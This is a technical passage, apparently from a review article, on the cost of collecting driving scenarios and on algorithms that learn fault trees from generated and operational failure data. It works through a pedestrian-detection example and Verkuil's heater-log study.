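Glasmacher and colleagues calculated the cost of a recorded scenario from expert estimates of the work needed to label ten seconds of driving. A scenario costs €90 when recorded by a drone, €240 by roadside sensors and €740 by a car's own sensors. By the rule of three, about 30,000 scenarios are needed for a 95% chance of recording at least one example of a category that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios. Recording that many would cost €2.7 million with drones or €22 million with cars, and may produce only one example. Automatic search costs much less per scenario but reintroduces the errors that careful labelling removes.

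Engineers can also generate artificial scenarios from a distribution fitted to recorded ones. Glasmacher and colleagues found that this can replace some, but not all, of the recording at lower cost. With too few real scenarios, the generator made more errors, and beyond some point it could not reach the required coverage. Generated scenarios also fill gaps only within the categories and parameters that engineers have already chosen.

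De Gelder and colleagues consider it practically impossible for one organisation to collect a sufficiently complete set of scenarios for a system that operates in several European countries. They write that new scenarios are not unusual even after millions of kilometres of driving. They propose that companies share mined scenarios, which contain no raw sensor data and reveal little about the vehicle that recorded them. Estimating exposure would also require the companies to share how many hours they drove, on which roads, and which search rules they used, because a count of cut-ins can't be converted into a rate without this information.

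## Recovering known fault trees from generated failure data

Scenario counts don't show which faults would make the vehicle fail. Several algorithms can infer this from failure records and represent it as a fault tree. To test one, researchers generate failure data from a known tree and check whether the algorithm recovers the tree from the data alone. They can compare the result with the correct tree, which is rarely known for driving logs. But the generated data follow rules the researchers chose, so a successful recovery doesn't show that real records follow the same rules.

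### Reading cut sets from a table

The table below shows the pedestrian tree in the form most of these algorithms need. C means that the camera misses the pedestrian, L that the lidar misses the pedestrian, and P that the planner fails. The last column shows how many times each row would appear, on average, in a million encounters, given the probabilities assumed earlier.

| Row | C | L | P | Vehicle fails to brake | Expected count per million |
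|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 970,103 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,799 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19,798 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

Lazarova-Molnar, Niloofar and Barta (2020), in *Data-Driven Fault Tree Modeling for Reliability Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems*, read the minimal cut sets directly from such a table, and Jimenez-Roa and colleagues use the same procedure:

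1. List the faults in every row where the vehicle fails: {C, L}, {P}, {C, P}, {L, P} and {C, L, P}.
2. Take the smallest set, {P}, as a minimal cut set.
3. Delete all other sets that contain P, which leaves {C, L}.
4. Repeat until the list is empty. {C, L} is the second minimal cut set.

Joining the two sets with an OR gate gives (C AND L) OR P, the original tree. If the table is complete and error-free, and further faults never restore the system, this procedure always finds the correct structure function. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they handle large or imperfect tables and how they draw the result.

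### One structure function, several drawings

The same table fits a different tree, (C OR P) AND (L OR P). Expanding it gives four combinations: C with L, C with P, L with P, and P alone. The two that pair P with another fault are redundant because P alone causes a failure, which leaves {C, L} and {P}. The two trees agree in all eight rows, so recording more encounters can't distinguish them.

An engineer would read the two trees differently. In (C AND L) OR P, the vehicle first has to detect the pedestrian and then plan a response. In (C OR P) AND (L OR P), it has a camera channel and a lidar channel, and each depends on the planner. The planner appears twice in the second tree. Someone who overlooks that both entries are the same planner could multiply the channels' failure probabilities, 0.010099 × 0.020098, and get 0.000203, which is about a third below the correct figure of 0.0003.

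Each algorithm chooses among equivalent trees by convention. Lazarova-Molnar and colleagues start from an OR of the minimal cut sets and then simplify, so their method would draw (C AND L) OR P. In *Fault Trees from Data*, Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga convert their final tree to an AND of ORs, which gives (C OR P) AND (L OR P). Both methods could recover the pedestrian tree perfectly and still produce different diagrams, so a fair test compares structure functions or minimal cut sets. For the same reason, the gates in a learned tree are not evidence of how the components are connected inside the vehicle.

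### Decision trees

According to Jimenez-Roa and colleagues, Madden and Nolan made the first attempt to learn fault trees from data in the 1990s. Their algorithm, IFT, uses simulated records of developing faults and builds on ID3, a method by Quinlan for learning decision trees. A decision tree asks about one variable at a time, and ID3 chooses the question that leaves the least uncertainty about the answer. It measures uncertainty by entropy. For a group of rows in which a share p ends in failure, the entropy is

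H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Five of the eight rows in the pedestrian table end in failure, so the entropy is 0.954 if the rows count equally. Splitting on the planner gives four rows that all end in failure, with an entropy of 0, and four rows with one failure, with an entropy of 0.811. The average is 0.406. Splitting on the camera or the lidar first gives an average of 0.906, so ID3 splits on the planner first and then on the two sensors.

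To get a fault tree, one collects the paths that end in failure, which here are "P" and "not P, but C and L". Joining them with OR and simplifying gives P OR (C AND L).

Decision trees can predict failures without identifying their causes, and Jimenez-Roa and colleagues consider it unclear whether IFT guarantees that its trees show cause and effect. Suppose the table also has a column for a warning light that comes on whenever the planner fails. That column predicts system failures as well as the planner column does, so the algorithm might put the light in the tree instead of the planner.

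### LIFT and recorded intermediate events

Nauta, Bucur and Stoelinga (2018), in *LIFT*, try to exclude such false causes with the Mantel–Haenszel test, which Mantel and Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease. It checks whether two events are still associated when other recorded conditions are held constant. In this invented example, fog makes both sensors worse:

| Encounters | Both miss | Only camera misses | Only lidar misses | Neither misses |
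|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in clear weather | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| 1,000 in fog | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| All 2,000 | 260 | 340 | 340 | 1,060 |

Over all 2,000 encounters, the lidar misses 43% of the pedestrians that the camera misses and only 24% of the others, as if one sensor's failure made the other more likely. In clear weather, though, the lidar misses 10% in both cases, and in fog it misses 50% in both cases. For each kind of weather, the test calculates

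(both miss × neither misses − only camera × only lidar) / number of encounters

The test adds up the results and compares the sum with what chance could produce. Here each result is zero, so the test finds no direct link between the sensors. This works only if the table has a column for fog. Unrecorded common causes are a serious problem in logs from working machines.

LIFT also needs a column for every intermediate event in the tree. For the pedestrian tree, this would be "pedestrian goes undetected". With that column, the data can show that the two sensor faults together produce this event, and that either this event or a planner failure stops the vehicle from braking, which supports the tree (C AND L) OR P. However, an engineer has to think of the intermediate event and arrange for it to be recorded, so part of the tree's structure comes from an expert.

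LIFT's running time can grow exponentially with the number of recorded events. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues judge that it works well for small problems with little noise in the data.

### Evolving a tree

The algorithm by Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga needs only the basic events and the top event. It starts with two simple trees, one that joins all the basic events with AND and one that joins them with OR. It then changes the trees at random, using seven operations:

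- create a gate that takes over some inputs of an existing gate
- change a gate from AND to OR, or the reverse
- delete a gate and pass its inputs to the gate above
- disconnect a basic event
- connect a basic event that is missing from the tree
- move a basic event to another gate
- swap branches between two trees

The algorithm scores each new tree by the share of records for which it predicts the top event correctly, keeps the best trees and repeats the process. It stops when a tree predicts every record correctly, when the best tree no longer improves, or after a set number of rounds. For the pedestrian table, starting from C OR L OR P, moving C and L under a new AND gate can be enough.

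Linard and colleagues tested the algorithms on 100 random trees with 6 to 15 basic events, using between 200 and about 230,000 generated records per tree. On average, the training data contained two thirds of the possible combinations of faults. The test covered all of them, so the algorithms also had to predict outcomes for combinations missing from the training data. C4.5, a successor of ID3, was among the most accurate methods but slow. A support vector machine was similarly accurate, but it predicts failures without producing a tree. The researchers describe the accuracy and speed of their own algorithm as reasonably good, and LIFT did less well. Accuracy fell as the number of basic events grew.

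A variant of the algorithm takes part of the tree from an expert and learns the rest. With the top two layers fixed, its accuracy stayed above 95% and it ran up to ten times faster. This suggests that combining expert knowledge with data works better than using data alone. But the fixed layers came from the true tree. The algorithm cannot change fixed layers, so if an expert supplies a wrong gate, it stays in the result regardless of the data.

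For a more realistic test, Linard and colleagues used seven published fault trees with 6 to 14 basic events, including those of a pressure tank and a cardiac assist system. Because many of the failures were rare, they generated ten million records for each tree, using its published failure probabilities. Their algorithm was the fastest or second fastest on every tree and always among the most accurate. In some cases, other methods had no result after a week.

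Rare failures also make accuracy a poor score to optimise. In the million pedestrian encounters, the starting tree C AND L AND P is right 999,700 times, or 99.97%, although it misses almost every failure. If the eight rows count equally, the same tree is right in only four of them. Finding the failures therefore barely raises accuracy on realistic data, and a reported accuracy above 99% means little unless one knows how common failures were. *Data-driven Inference of Fault Tree models*, a thesis that collects several of these methods, refers to a 2024 successor that uses measures based on a confusion matrix, which counts missed failures and false alarms separately.

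### Trading size against accuracy

Scoring trees by accuracy alone doesn't limit their size. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues showed this with the fault tree of a spacecraft propulsion system, which has 23 elements (basic events and gates, counting each repeat of an event). When they optimised only accuracy, the trees grew from the tenth round onwards to about 100 elements without becoming more accurate. After about four hours, the algorithm had not found an exact tree.

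Their own algorithm, FT-MOEA, uses the same seven operations but minimises three quantities at once: the number of elements, the share of records predicted wrongly, and the difference between the tree's minimal cut sets and those in the data. It calculates this difference from two tables, D for the data and F for the tree, which have one row per minimal cut set and one column per basic event:

cut set error = 1 − tr(D Fᵀ F Dᵀ) / √(tr((D Dᵀ)²) × tr((F Fᵀ)²))

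Here ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a table, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The error is 0 if both tables contain the same sets. For a pedestrian tree that contains only the planner, the error is 1 − 1/√5, or 0.55. The same tree is wrong in only 200 of a million encounters, so the missing cause of failure shows up in the cut set error but hardly affects accuracy.

FT-MOEA first keeps each tree unless another is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. A small tree with a few errors can therefore remain alongside a larger one with none. At the end, the algorithm chooses a small tree with small errors from this group.

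For the propulsion system, FT-MOEA found a tree with no errors after 20 rounds and about 20 minutes. It had 14 elements, down from 23 in the published tree, because the published tree contained redundant parts. Another known tree, for the risk of Covid-19 infection on building sites, shrank from 33 elements to 13. The smaller trees are easier to read, but they lose intermediate events that the experts had named. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues had to interpret the new intermediate events themselves.

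They used six known trees in all:

| Tree | Basic events | Possible combinations | Elements | Minimal cut sets | Faults per minimal cut set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container seal | 6 | 64 | 10 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Pressure tank | 6 | 64 | 11 | 5 | 1–2 |
| Covid-19 infection | 9 | 512 | 33 | 6 | 3–4 |
| Test tree by Lazarova-Molnar and colleagues | 8 | 256 | 13 | 6 | 3–6 |
| Propulsion system | 8 | 256 | 23 | 7 | 2 |
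| Ship mooring | 13 | 8,192 | 25 | 13 | 1 |

The mooring tree has by far the most combinations, but FT-MOEA recovered it almost immediately because every fault in it causes a failure on its own. The tree by Lazarova-Molnar and colleagues took the longest. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends on the number of minimal cut sets and the number of faults in each.

Preferring small trees can prevent the search from finding an exact solution. When the researchers minimised only the two errors, they found an exact solution for all the trees, but every other combination of goals, including all three together, failed on at least one. Calculating the cut sets of large trees is also slow. In one run that started from a tree with 98 elements, the first three rounds took about three days.

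*Data-Driven Inference of Fault Tree Models Exploiting Symmetry and Modularisation* (Jimenez-Roa, Volk and Stoelinga, 2022) presents SymLearn, a method that handles larger systems by splitting the problem into parts. SymLearn first extracts the minimal cut sets from the data. It then looks for groups of cut sets that share no basic events and learns each group separately. In the pedestrian tree, {P} and {C, L} are two such groups. SymLearn also looks for symmetries, where swapping components leaves the cut sets unchanged, and learns only one of the symmetric halves.

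In two tests with independent groups, SymLearn always found an exact tree and FT-MOEA did not. In a third test, with a symmetric truss bridge, FT-MOEA also made errors. Jimenez-Roa, Volk and Stoelinga attribute FT-MOEA's errors to its bias toward small trees and to local optima, which are trees that small changes can't improve. But SymLearn relies on cut sets read from the table, so it needs data without errors.

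### Time series and failure rates

Lazarova-Molnar and colleagues start from a record of the times at which each component, and the whole system, failed and resumed working, because a table of combinations doesn't show how long a component works before it fails. Whenever something changes, their software adds a row to a table with the state of every component. A component with three states, such as a power supply that can be working, defective or failed, becomes two yes-or-no columns. The software then finds the minimal cut sets and simplifies them into a tree. It can also recognise voting gates, whose output occurs if, for example, at least two of three inputs do.

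The times between changes provide the failure rates. In one generated record, a component fails at time 4.59, works again at 5.05 and fails again at 8.29. It has therefore worked for 4.59 and 3.24 time units, and the researchers had set the average to 4. With enough such intervals, the software can fit a probability distribution to the working times and another to the repair times. If both rates are constant, the long-run share of time a component is out of service is

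unavailability = average repair time / (average repair time + average working time)

For components that age, the software simulates the system in small time steps. It tracks the probability of each state and how long the component has been in it.

In the main test, the software received 10,000 failure and repair times generated from a tree with eight basic events, and it found all the minimal cut sets. Every component worked for 10 time units on average and took 2 to repair, so it was out of service a sixth of the time. At that rate, six particular components are out of service together about once in 47,000 observations. If each were out of service only 1% of the time, this would happen about once in a trillion observations. The test shows that the procedure works, but under conditions far more favourable than those in a safety-critical system. Lazarova-Molnar and colleagues recommend the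 method for systems that aren't safety-critical, where faults are common and harmless.

In *Data-driven extraction and analysis of repairable fault trees from time series data*, Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar (2023) examined the effect of missing fault combinations using two known trees, one for a computer with two processors and one for a radio control centre that keeps trains apart. They tried to fill the gaps with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each fault as separate evidence for or against a system failure. The table shows the average share of true minimal cut sets found.

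| Data available | Computer | Computer, with classifier | Rail control | Rail control, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 42% | 13% | 35% |
| 50% | 40% | 55% | 48% | 66% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% | 78% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | not needed | 100% | not needed |

The reported accuracies are about 99% or more throughout, even where the method found only 11% of the cut sets. Accuracy is this high because very few of the possible combinations of faults are minimal cut sets, so a program that returned no cut sets would be more than 99.6% accurate.

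Incomplete data make the system look too reliable. Without the classifier, the method treats combinations missing from the data as safe unless they contain a known cut set. With 10% of the data, it estimated the computer's unavailability at 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too low by a factor of about 20,000 (the true value is 6.4 × 10⁻⁶). For rail control, the estimate was too low by a factor of 38.

The classifier instead errs on the high side, which Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar regard as more cautious. Its estimate for the computer was almost exactly right even with 10% of the data, probably because a few cut sets account for nearly all the risk. Its estimate for rail control was about 200,000 times too high on average, though results varied widely between runs.

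In a small example from the same paper, ten records of a system with five basic events cover only 7 of the 32 possible combinations. Another five can be deduced, such as that a system with no faults works. The classifier's outputs for the other 20 are guesses. The minimal cut sets are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4} before the classifier is applied, and {1, 4} and {2, 4} afterwards. Fault 3 was present in all ten records, so they can't show whether it is needed for a failure.

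Learning the structure took 78 seconds for the computer, with 3,072 possible combinations, and 56 minutes for rail control, with 16,384.

### How many encounters are needed

An algorithm can learn that the camera and lidar faults together stop the vehicle from braking only if the data include that combination at least once. The combination occurs in 2 of 10,000 encounters, so by the rule of three, a 95% chance of recording it requires about 3/0.0002 = 15,000 encounters.

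A planner failure alone occurs about once in 10,000 encounters, so seeing one with the same confidence takes about 31,000 encounters. These two rows are enough to find both minimal cut sets. Seeing all eight rows would take about 150 million encounters, because all three faults so rarely occur together.

Jimenez-Roa and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every basic event a probability of 0.5. This makes all combinations equally likely, so 250,000 records contain each of the propulsion system's 256 combinations about a thousand times. This is a sensible way to test the search algorithm, but it removes the main difficulty with real failure data. They write that complete data for complex systems are virtually impossible to obtain, and that the algorithm needs more testing with incomplete data.

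The number of encounters needed also grows quickly with the number of sensors. If a radar were added that missed 1% of pedestrians independently of the other sensors, all three would miss the same pedestrian in 2 of every million encounters. A 95% chance of seeing this at least once would require 1.5 million encounters. A more reliable backup would require even more, because joint failures would be rarer.

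### Errors and missing columns

One wrong entry can ruin a tree built directly from cut sets. If someone mistakenly marks a single encounter in row 2 as a failure, {C} looks like a minimal cut set, so the procedure deletes {C, L} and returns C OR P. This tree predicts failure in 1% of encounters, about 34 times the true rate.

The algorithm by Linard and colleagues is more tolerant of wrong labels because it counts how often each row occurs, so one wrong label among 9,799 correct ones makes no difference. But it fails when errors are as common as faults. If 1% of the camera entries are wrong, about 198 of the 19,798 encounters in row 3 move to row 4, where they look like cases in which both sensors missed the pedestrian and the vehicle braked anyway. Only about 198 genuine failures remain in row 4, so the evidence for and against the cut set is equally strong. With more errors, the most accurate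 tree for these records leaves out the cut set. The record of camera misses therefore needs a lower error rate than the camera itself.

In tests where up to 5% of the records contained a wrong value, Linard and colleagues found their method relatively robust compared with the other methods, but accuracy dropped whenever there was noise. Noise also affects FT-MOEA's most useful measure, the comparison of cut sets, which Jimenez-Roa and colleagues advise using only if the data are guaranteed to be free of errors.

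A missing column has a similar effect. Without the planner column, the table contains 970,200 encounters with no recorded fault, and the vehicle failed in 97 of them and braked normally in the other 970,103. An algorithm that maximises accuracy treats the 97 as errors and returns C AND L, which misses a third of all failures. The tree doesn't show that a cause is missing, though the unexplained failures in the table do. Reading off the cut sets produces a more obvious error, because the smallest failing set is now empty and the resulting tree describes a system that always fails.

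Jimenez-Roa and colleagues also tested FT-MOEA on data with up to six added columns unrelated to the failure. FT-MOEA removed all of them, while the version that optimised only accuracy removed them inconsistently. Removing irrelevant columns is useful when engineers don't know which measurements matter and record everything, but it doesn't help with a fault that nobody recorded.

### Repairs and faults that help

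Most of the methods assume that a failure and its causes appear in the same row of data. This holds in the generated time series, where the system fails when the last necessary component fails and recovers as soon as one of those components is repaired. In a vehicle, a failure can come after its cause has ended. If the planner freezes for a fifth of a second and the vehicle hits something a second later, the data recorded at impact show a working planner. Engineers therefore have to decide how far back to look for causes, and a longer window also picks up unrelated faults.

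A further fault can restore a safe state. Suppose a damaged camera keeps reporting an empty road, and the software acts on that report. If the camera then loses power, the software detects that the images have stopped and brakes the car. The false report therefore causes a failure only while the camera has power. No tree made only of AND and OR gates can represent this. The cut set {false report} would predict a failure whether or not the camera loses power. Linard and colleagues write that their method could be extended with NOT gates, but their experiments use only AND and OR.

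### When the order of faults matters

All the trees so far are static, meaning that the outcome depends on which faults occur but not on their order. Suppose a vehicle has a main computer, a spare, and a switch that hands over control. If the switch breaks and then the main computer fails, the vehicle loses control. If the main computer fails first and the switch breaks after the handover, the spare keeps driving. A table without times records "switch broken, main computer failed" in both cases, so a static algorithm treats the difference in outcome as noise.

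Dynamic fault trees have additional gates for such systems. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes the priority-AND gate, which triggers only if its inputs occur in a set order, and the simultaneous-AND gate, which requires them to occur at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the SPARE gate, which activates spare units one after another as units fail, until none are left. Another gate represents functional dependency, where one event disables several components.

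Repairs also make fault trees harder to recover. *Transient Evaluation of Non-Markovian Models by Stochastic State Classes and Simulation* (2024) models a system with mains power and a backup battery. One of its priority-AND gates fails only if the battery breaks before the mains do, and repairing the mains reverses the failure. To learn such a gate, an algorithm needs the start and end times of each fault.

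Linard and colleagues left dynamic trees for future work because they require time series. *Data-driven Inference of Fault Tree models* reports that Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar have since proposed a method for learning them from time series and truth tables that include time. Learning dynamic trees also takes more data, because each order of faults counts as a separate case. If camera and lidar faults occur together in 2 of 10,000 encounters and either is equally likely to come first, a 95% chance of seeing both faults together requires about 15,000 encounters, and a 95% chance of seeing them in one particular order requires about 30,000. Three faults can occur in six orders, and four faults in 24.

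## Fault trees learned from the logs of working machines

When an algorithm learns a fault tree from a working machine's logs, nobody has the correct tree to compare it with. The main example of this kind of learning is Verkuil's study of domestic heaters in the Netherlands, which uses five years of real records. Two other groups designed methods for operational logs but tested them on simulated or invented data.

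### From a log to a table

The algorithms need a table of true-or-false events, but logs don't come in that form. Between 2015 and 2020, heaters made by Intergas each sent one record a day, for a total of 31 million heater-days. Each record contains the day's minimum, maximum, average and range for 27 sensors, along with 11 types of failure that the heater diagnoses itself.

Someone first has to choose the top event. "Heater does not start" and "heater stops after a short time" are both system failures, but they can have completely different causes. Verkuil used the 11 self-diagnosed failures as top events and learned separate trees for each. This is convenient, but it ties the trees to the manufacturer's definitions of failure. For example, the low-pressure warning comes on at 0.49 bar, a value the manufacturer chose.

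The software then turns the sensor readings into events by choosing a threshold for each sensor and failure. It tries every recorded value and keeps the one with the highest information gain, which is the drop in entropy when the days are split there. For the warning about cold supply water, the best threshold for the day's lowest return-water temperature was 21 °C, with a gain of 0.60. With equal numbers of failure days and normal days, a threshold that puts 92% of each on the correct side has about this gain. Verkuil allows only one threshold per sensor in each tree, so a tree can't show that both very high and very low pressure are dangerous.

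The study pairs each failure day with the same heater's most recent normal day to get equal numbers of both. Both days come from the same house and installation, which makes the comparison fairer. But if the pressure drops slowly over a week, the last normal day already looks much like the failure day, and the pairing hides some of the warning signs.

Pairing also makes failures look far more common than they are. Low-pressure warnings occurred on about 52,000 heater-days, or 0.17% of the total, but failures make up half of the paired table. Suppose a sensor event happens on 90% of failure days and 5% of normal days. Then 95% of the days with this event are failure days in the paired table, compared with only 3% in the whole fleet. Verkuil therefore cautions that the probabilities in the trees apply only to the paired data.

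Engineers also have to align events in time. If a table has one row per day, a pressure drop an hour before a failure looks the same as one an hour after it. Cars keep finer records, at irregular intervals. *Harnessing Event Sensory Data for Error Pattern Prediction in Vehicles* (2024) describes data from 1.7 million vehicles with about 150 trouble codes each, all recorded with a time and mileage. To turn such a log into a table, engineers have to decide how far apart two codes can be and still share a row. Conventional fault codes also show what has gone wrong locally but not why, according to *SDVDiag* (2026), a paper on diagnosing software-defined vehicles.

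About 90% of the heaters missed at least one daily reading, either because the network lost the message or because the heater had failed. Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar (2021) warn that leaving out incomplete records, the most common remedy, can bias the estimates. The bias can be severe when the fault itself stops the recording. For example, if a power fault stops a heater from reporting, the table has no row for that day, so the learned tree leaves out the power fault.

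Other records contain impossible values. Some temperature sensors occasionally reported 327.67 °C, the largest number their memory can store. Verkuil attributes such readings to temporarily faulty or disconnected sensors. The study excludes heaters with clearly corrupt data but keeps these extreme readings, because real data contain them.

### What the heater trees contain

The software builds the trees with a modified version of LIFT. It tries gates with up to three inputs and keeps the one that agrees best with the event above it. It measures agreement by the phi coefficient:

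φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of days on which both the gate's condition and the event above it occur, d is the number with neither, and b and c are the numbers with only one or the other. φ is 1 when the two agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A tree's score is the φ of its top gate, and every gate below must score at least as high.

The original LIFT used the Mantel–Haenszel test, which controls for other recorded conditions. Verkuil replaced it with the phi coefficient because the test's value changes with the size of the data set. The phi coefficient does not control for those conditions, so the heater trees lack LIFT's protection against common causes.

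With 11 failures and four daily statistics, the study produced 44 trees. The table shows the best tree for five of the failures.

| Failure | Score | Main contents of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Supply water reads 0 °C | 0.96 | supply temperature at or below 0 °C, zero tap flow, zero pressure |
| Return water reads 0 °C | 0.96 | return temperature at or below 0 °C, zero pressure, low supply temperature |
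| Fault in supply-water sensor | 0.35 | large daily swings in several temperatures, pump activity |
| No flame | 0.30 | 20 of the 27 sensors |
| Sensor fault at self-check | no significant tree | |

Most of the other failures also scored between 0.21 and 0.35. The two best trees are the least informative because they largely repeat how the heater defines the warning. The heater gives the first warning when the supply water reads 0 °C, and the algorithm linked that warning to a supply temperature of 0 °C or less. This is a useful check of the software, but it doesn't explain why the water reads 0 °C.

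Verkuil attributes the zero pressure in the same tree to a temporary lack of water pressure, but it could also come from a disconnected sensor, which can report zero. A second tree for this warning, with a score of 0.95, makes an electrical fault more plausible. This tree uses the day's highest boiler and outdoor temperatures, and for these two sensors an impossible reading of 327.67 °C is more common in the data than realistic values.

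In the tree for "no flame", the strongest inputs are low water temperatures. But water cools in a heater without a flame, so the low temperatures may be a result of the failure rather than a cause, and daily records can't show which came first.

Specialists at Intergas confirmed that the trees contain meaningful relationships. For failures they already understood well, they agreed that the tree included the relevant sensors. This is weak validation, because people shown a finished tree can often think of a reason for each connection, and the specialists' agreement was most specific for the failures they already understood.

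Larger trees are also more likely to include the right sensors by chance. If a specialist considers three sensors important, a random selection of 20 out of 27 contains all three 39% of the time. A stronger test would be to ask specialists to tell the learned trees from decoys in which some sensors had been swapped at random. Another would be to predict failures in heaters the algorithm had not seen, since the reported scores come from the same records that produced the trees.

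Verkuil acknowledges that the trees show correlations, not proven causes, and that low-scoring trees may partly reflect noise. The method also adds the best gate at each step without reconsidering earlier ones, so it can miss a better tree. It can't represent failures that depend on the order of events.

### Causal tests on event logs

De Fazio, Depaire and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring failure processes via causality analysis*, use the order of events to look for causes. Their method combines sensor readings with messages about the state of each component, and works as follows:

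1. Divide the log into cases, each of which runs from normal operation through a failure and its repair to recovery.
2. Convert the data into timed events, such as a component going from "up" to "down" or a signal crossing a threshold.
3. For each change of state f, find the candidate causes. A candidate a must occur before f in the same case, within a set time, and make f more likely.
4. Compare a with every other candidate x by calculating ε = P(f | a and x) − P(f | x without a), and average the results.
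5. Keep the candidates whose average differs from zero in a t-test at the 5% level.
6. Combine these with AND and OR, and choose the combination with the highest average.

The result is a predictive fault tree. Its components can have intermediate states such as "failing", and it includes rules for recovery as well as failure.

The time limit in step 3 can exclude a real cause. De Fazio and colleagues use a limit of ten seconds in their example of a train with two engines, where the train fails one second after the engines do. But the temperature that stops both engines passes its threshold 30 seconds before they fail, so a ten-second limit would exclude it.

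They tested the method on a simulated system so that they could check the result against the true rules. The system had ten components and three sensors, and 100 simulated years produced 425 cases. Precision and recall for individual causes were both 97%, and 18 of the 20 learned rules were correct. Both errors were in the rules for the three middle components, each of which fails when both of its parts are down:

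| Middle component | True rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | both parts down | both parts down |
| Second | both parts down | one particular part down |
| Third | both parts down | both parts down and signal C above 85 |

The method therefore recovered only one of the three AND gates. For the second component, it reported a single point of failure that doesn't exist. For the third, signal C is a common cause that disables both parts at once, so it often accompanies their joint failure. The learned rule wrongly implies that the component keeps working if both parts fail from wear while C is low.

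De Fazio and colleagues also added false entries to the logs in 2,000 tests. Precision stayed stable while recall fell quickly, so the noise mostly made the method miss real causes. They caution that real logs may not divide clearly into cases, and that the number of possible rules could grow very large in a complex system. They recommend that experts first draw up a template from the system's layout, then use the data to refine it.

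### Checking an existing tree during operation

Engineers who already have a fault tree can use operational data to look for mistakes in it. *Safety + AI* (Gheraibia, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) describes one method. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, flags new records that fall outside it. The software then identifies the sensors responsible, calculates which other readings correlate with theirs, and checks whether the fault tree explains the anomaly.

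Their example is the fuel supply to one aircraft engine:

- If the flow drops because of a faulty pump, the tree explains it and needs no change.
- If the fuel cools from −20 to −65 °C and stops flowing, the software recommends adding an event, because the tree has none for temperature.
- If the central tank stops refilling the front tank, the tree contains the relevant events but doesn't predict the low fuel level. The software recommends checking the gate, and the researchers change it from AND to OR.

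All the data are hypothetical, so the example illustrates the procedure but doesn't show how often its advice would be right. The software also assumes that the system is healthy during learning, so it would treat a fault present from the start as normal.

The approach has a logical advantage over learning a tree from scratch, because a single correctly recorded case can prove a tree wrong. If the vehicle fails to brake even though the planner and at least one sensor worked, the pedestrian tree is missing a cause. But the case doesn't show how to correct the tree. In the fuel example, an unlisted leak in the front tank would explain the low level just as well as an OR gate. Gheraibia and colleagues warn that correlation doesn't necessarily imply causation.

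### Fog in the pedestrian tree

The central objection to learning from passive data is that a log records which events occur together, while a gate in a fault tree is a claim about what causes what. Suppose 5% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, and the log doesn't record the weather. Both sensors do worse in fog, but within each kind of weather their misses are independent. The overall miss rates are the same as before:

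| Weather | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Clear | 95% | 0.00526 | 0.01053 | 0.000055 |
| All | 100% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00105 |

The last figure is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.000055. Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.0002, which is too low by a factor of five. With planner failures included, the vehicle fails to brake in about 11.5 of 10,000 encounters, instead of the 3 calculated from the overall rates. The minimal cut sets are still correct, so a tree can have the right structure and give a badly wrong probability.

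The structure of the tree can also be wrong. The lidar misses 10.5% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, but only 1.9% of the others. An algorithm searching for causes of lidar misses could add the camera as an input, and engineers reviewing the tree could easily find a reason for the link, such as shared wiring. But if they installed a perfect camera, the lidar would still miss 2% of pedestrians. Collecting more data of the same kind would only make the misleading association more certain.

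An expert who thought of fog could add a separate branch for it to the fault tree. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) shows a similar tree for a container seal, with one branch for independent seal failures and another for a common cause.

### Conditional tests and domain constraints

If the log records fog, a conditional test like LIFT's removes the false link between the sensors, and the ε of De Fazio and colleagues is zero in each kind of weather. Without a record of fog, comparing the sensors only within encounters where the planner works leaves a difference of 0.086, because whether the planner works does not depend on the weather.

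An incomplete record helps only partly. If the log marks half of the foggy encounters as clear, the difference among those marked clear is still 0.059. A conditional test can therefore rule out a direct link if the log records the relevant conditions accurately, but a remaining association doesn't prove a cause.

Conditioning can also create false associations. Suppose a fleet uploads only the encounters in which the vehicle failed to brake. In these data, both sensors have missed the pedestrian whenever the planner works, so a working planner appears to be associated with missed detections, even though the two are unrelated in the complete data.

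Domain constraints use knowledge from outside the log. Engineers can forbid a link from the camera to the lidar if the design gives the camera no way to affect the lidar. An earlier paper with the same short title, *SDVDiag* (2026), combines such rules with human feedback on the learned causes, and reports better causal graphs and root cause analysis for an automated valet parking system. Constraints can exclude impossible links, but they don't show that the remaining ones are real. A wrong constraint also hides a real link, for example if the engineers overlook that both sensors depend on the same cleaning system.

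### Deliberate fault injection

Engineers can test for a cause by creating the fault. They could drive towards a dummy pedestrian many times, disabling the camera at random on about half the runs. Fog would then be about equally common with and without the camera. If camera failures cause lidar misses at the rate the log suggests, 300 runs without the camera should produce about 32 lidar misses. If fog alone explains why the two failures occur together in the log, there should be about six, provided the runs have the same mix of weather as the log.

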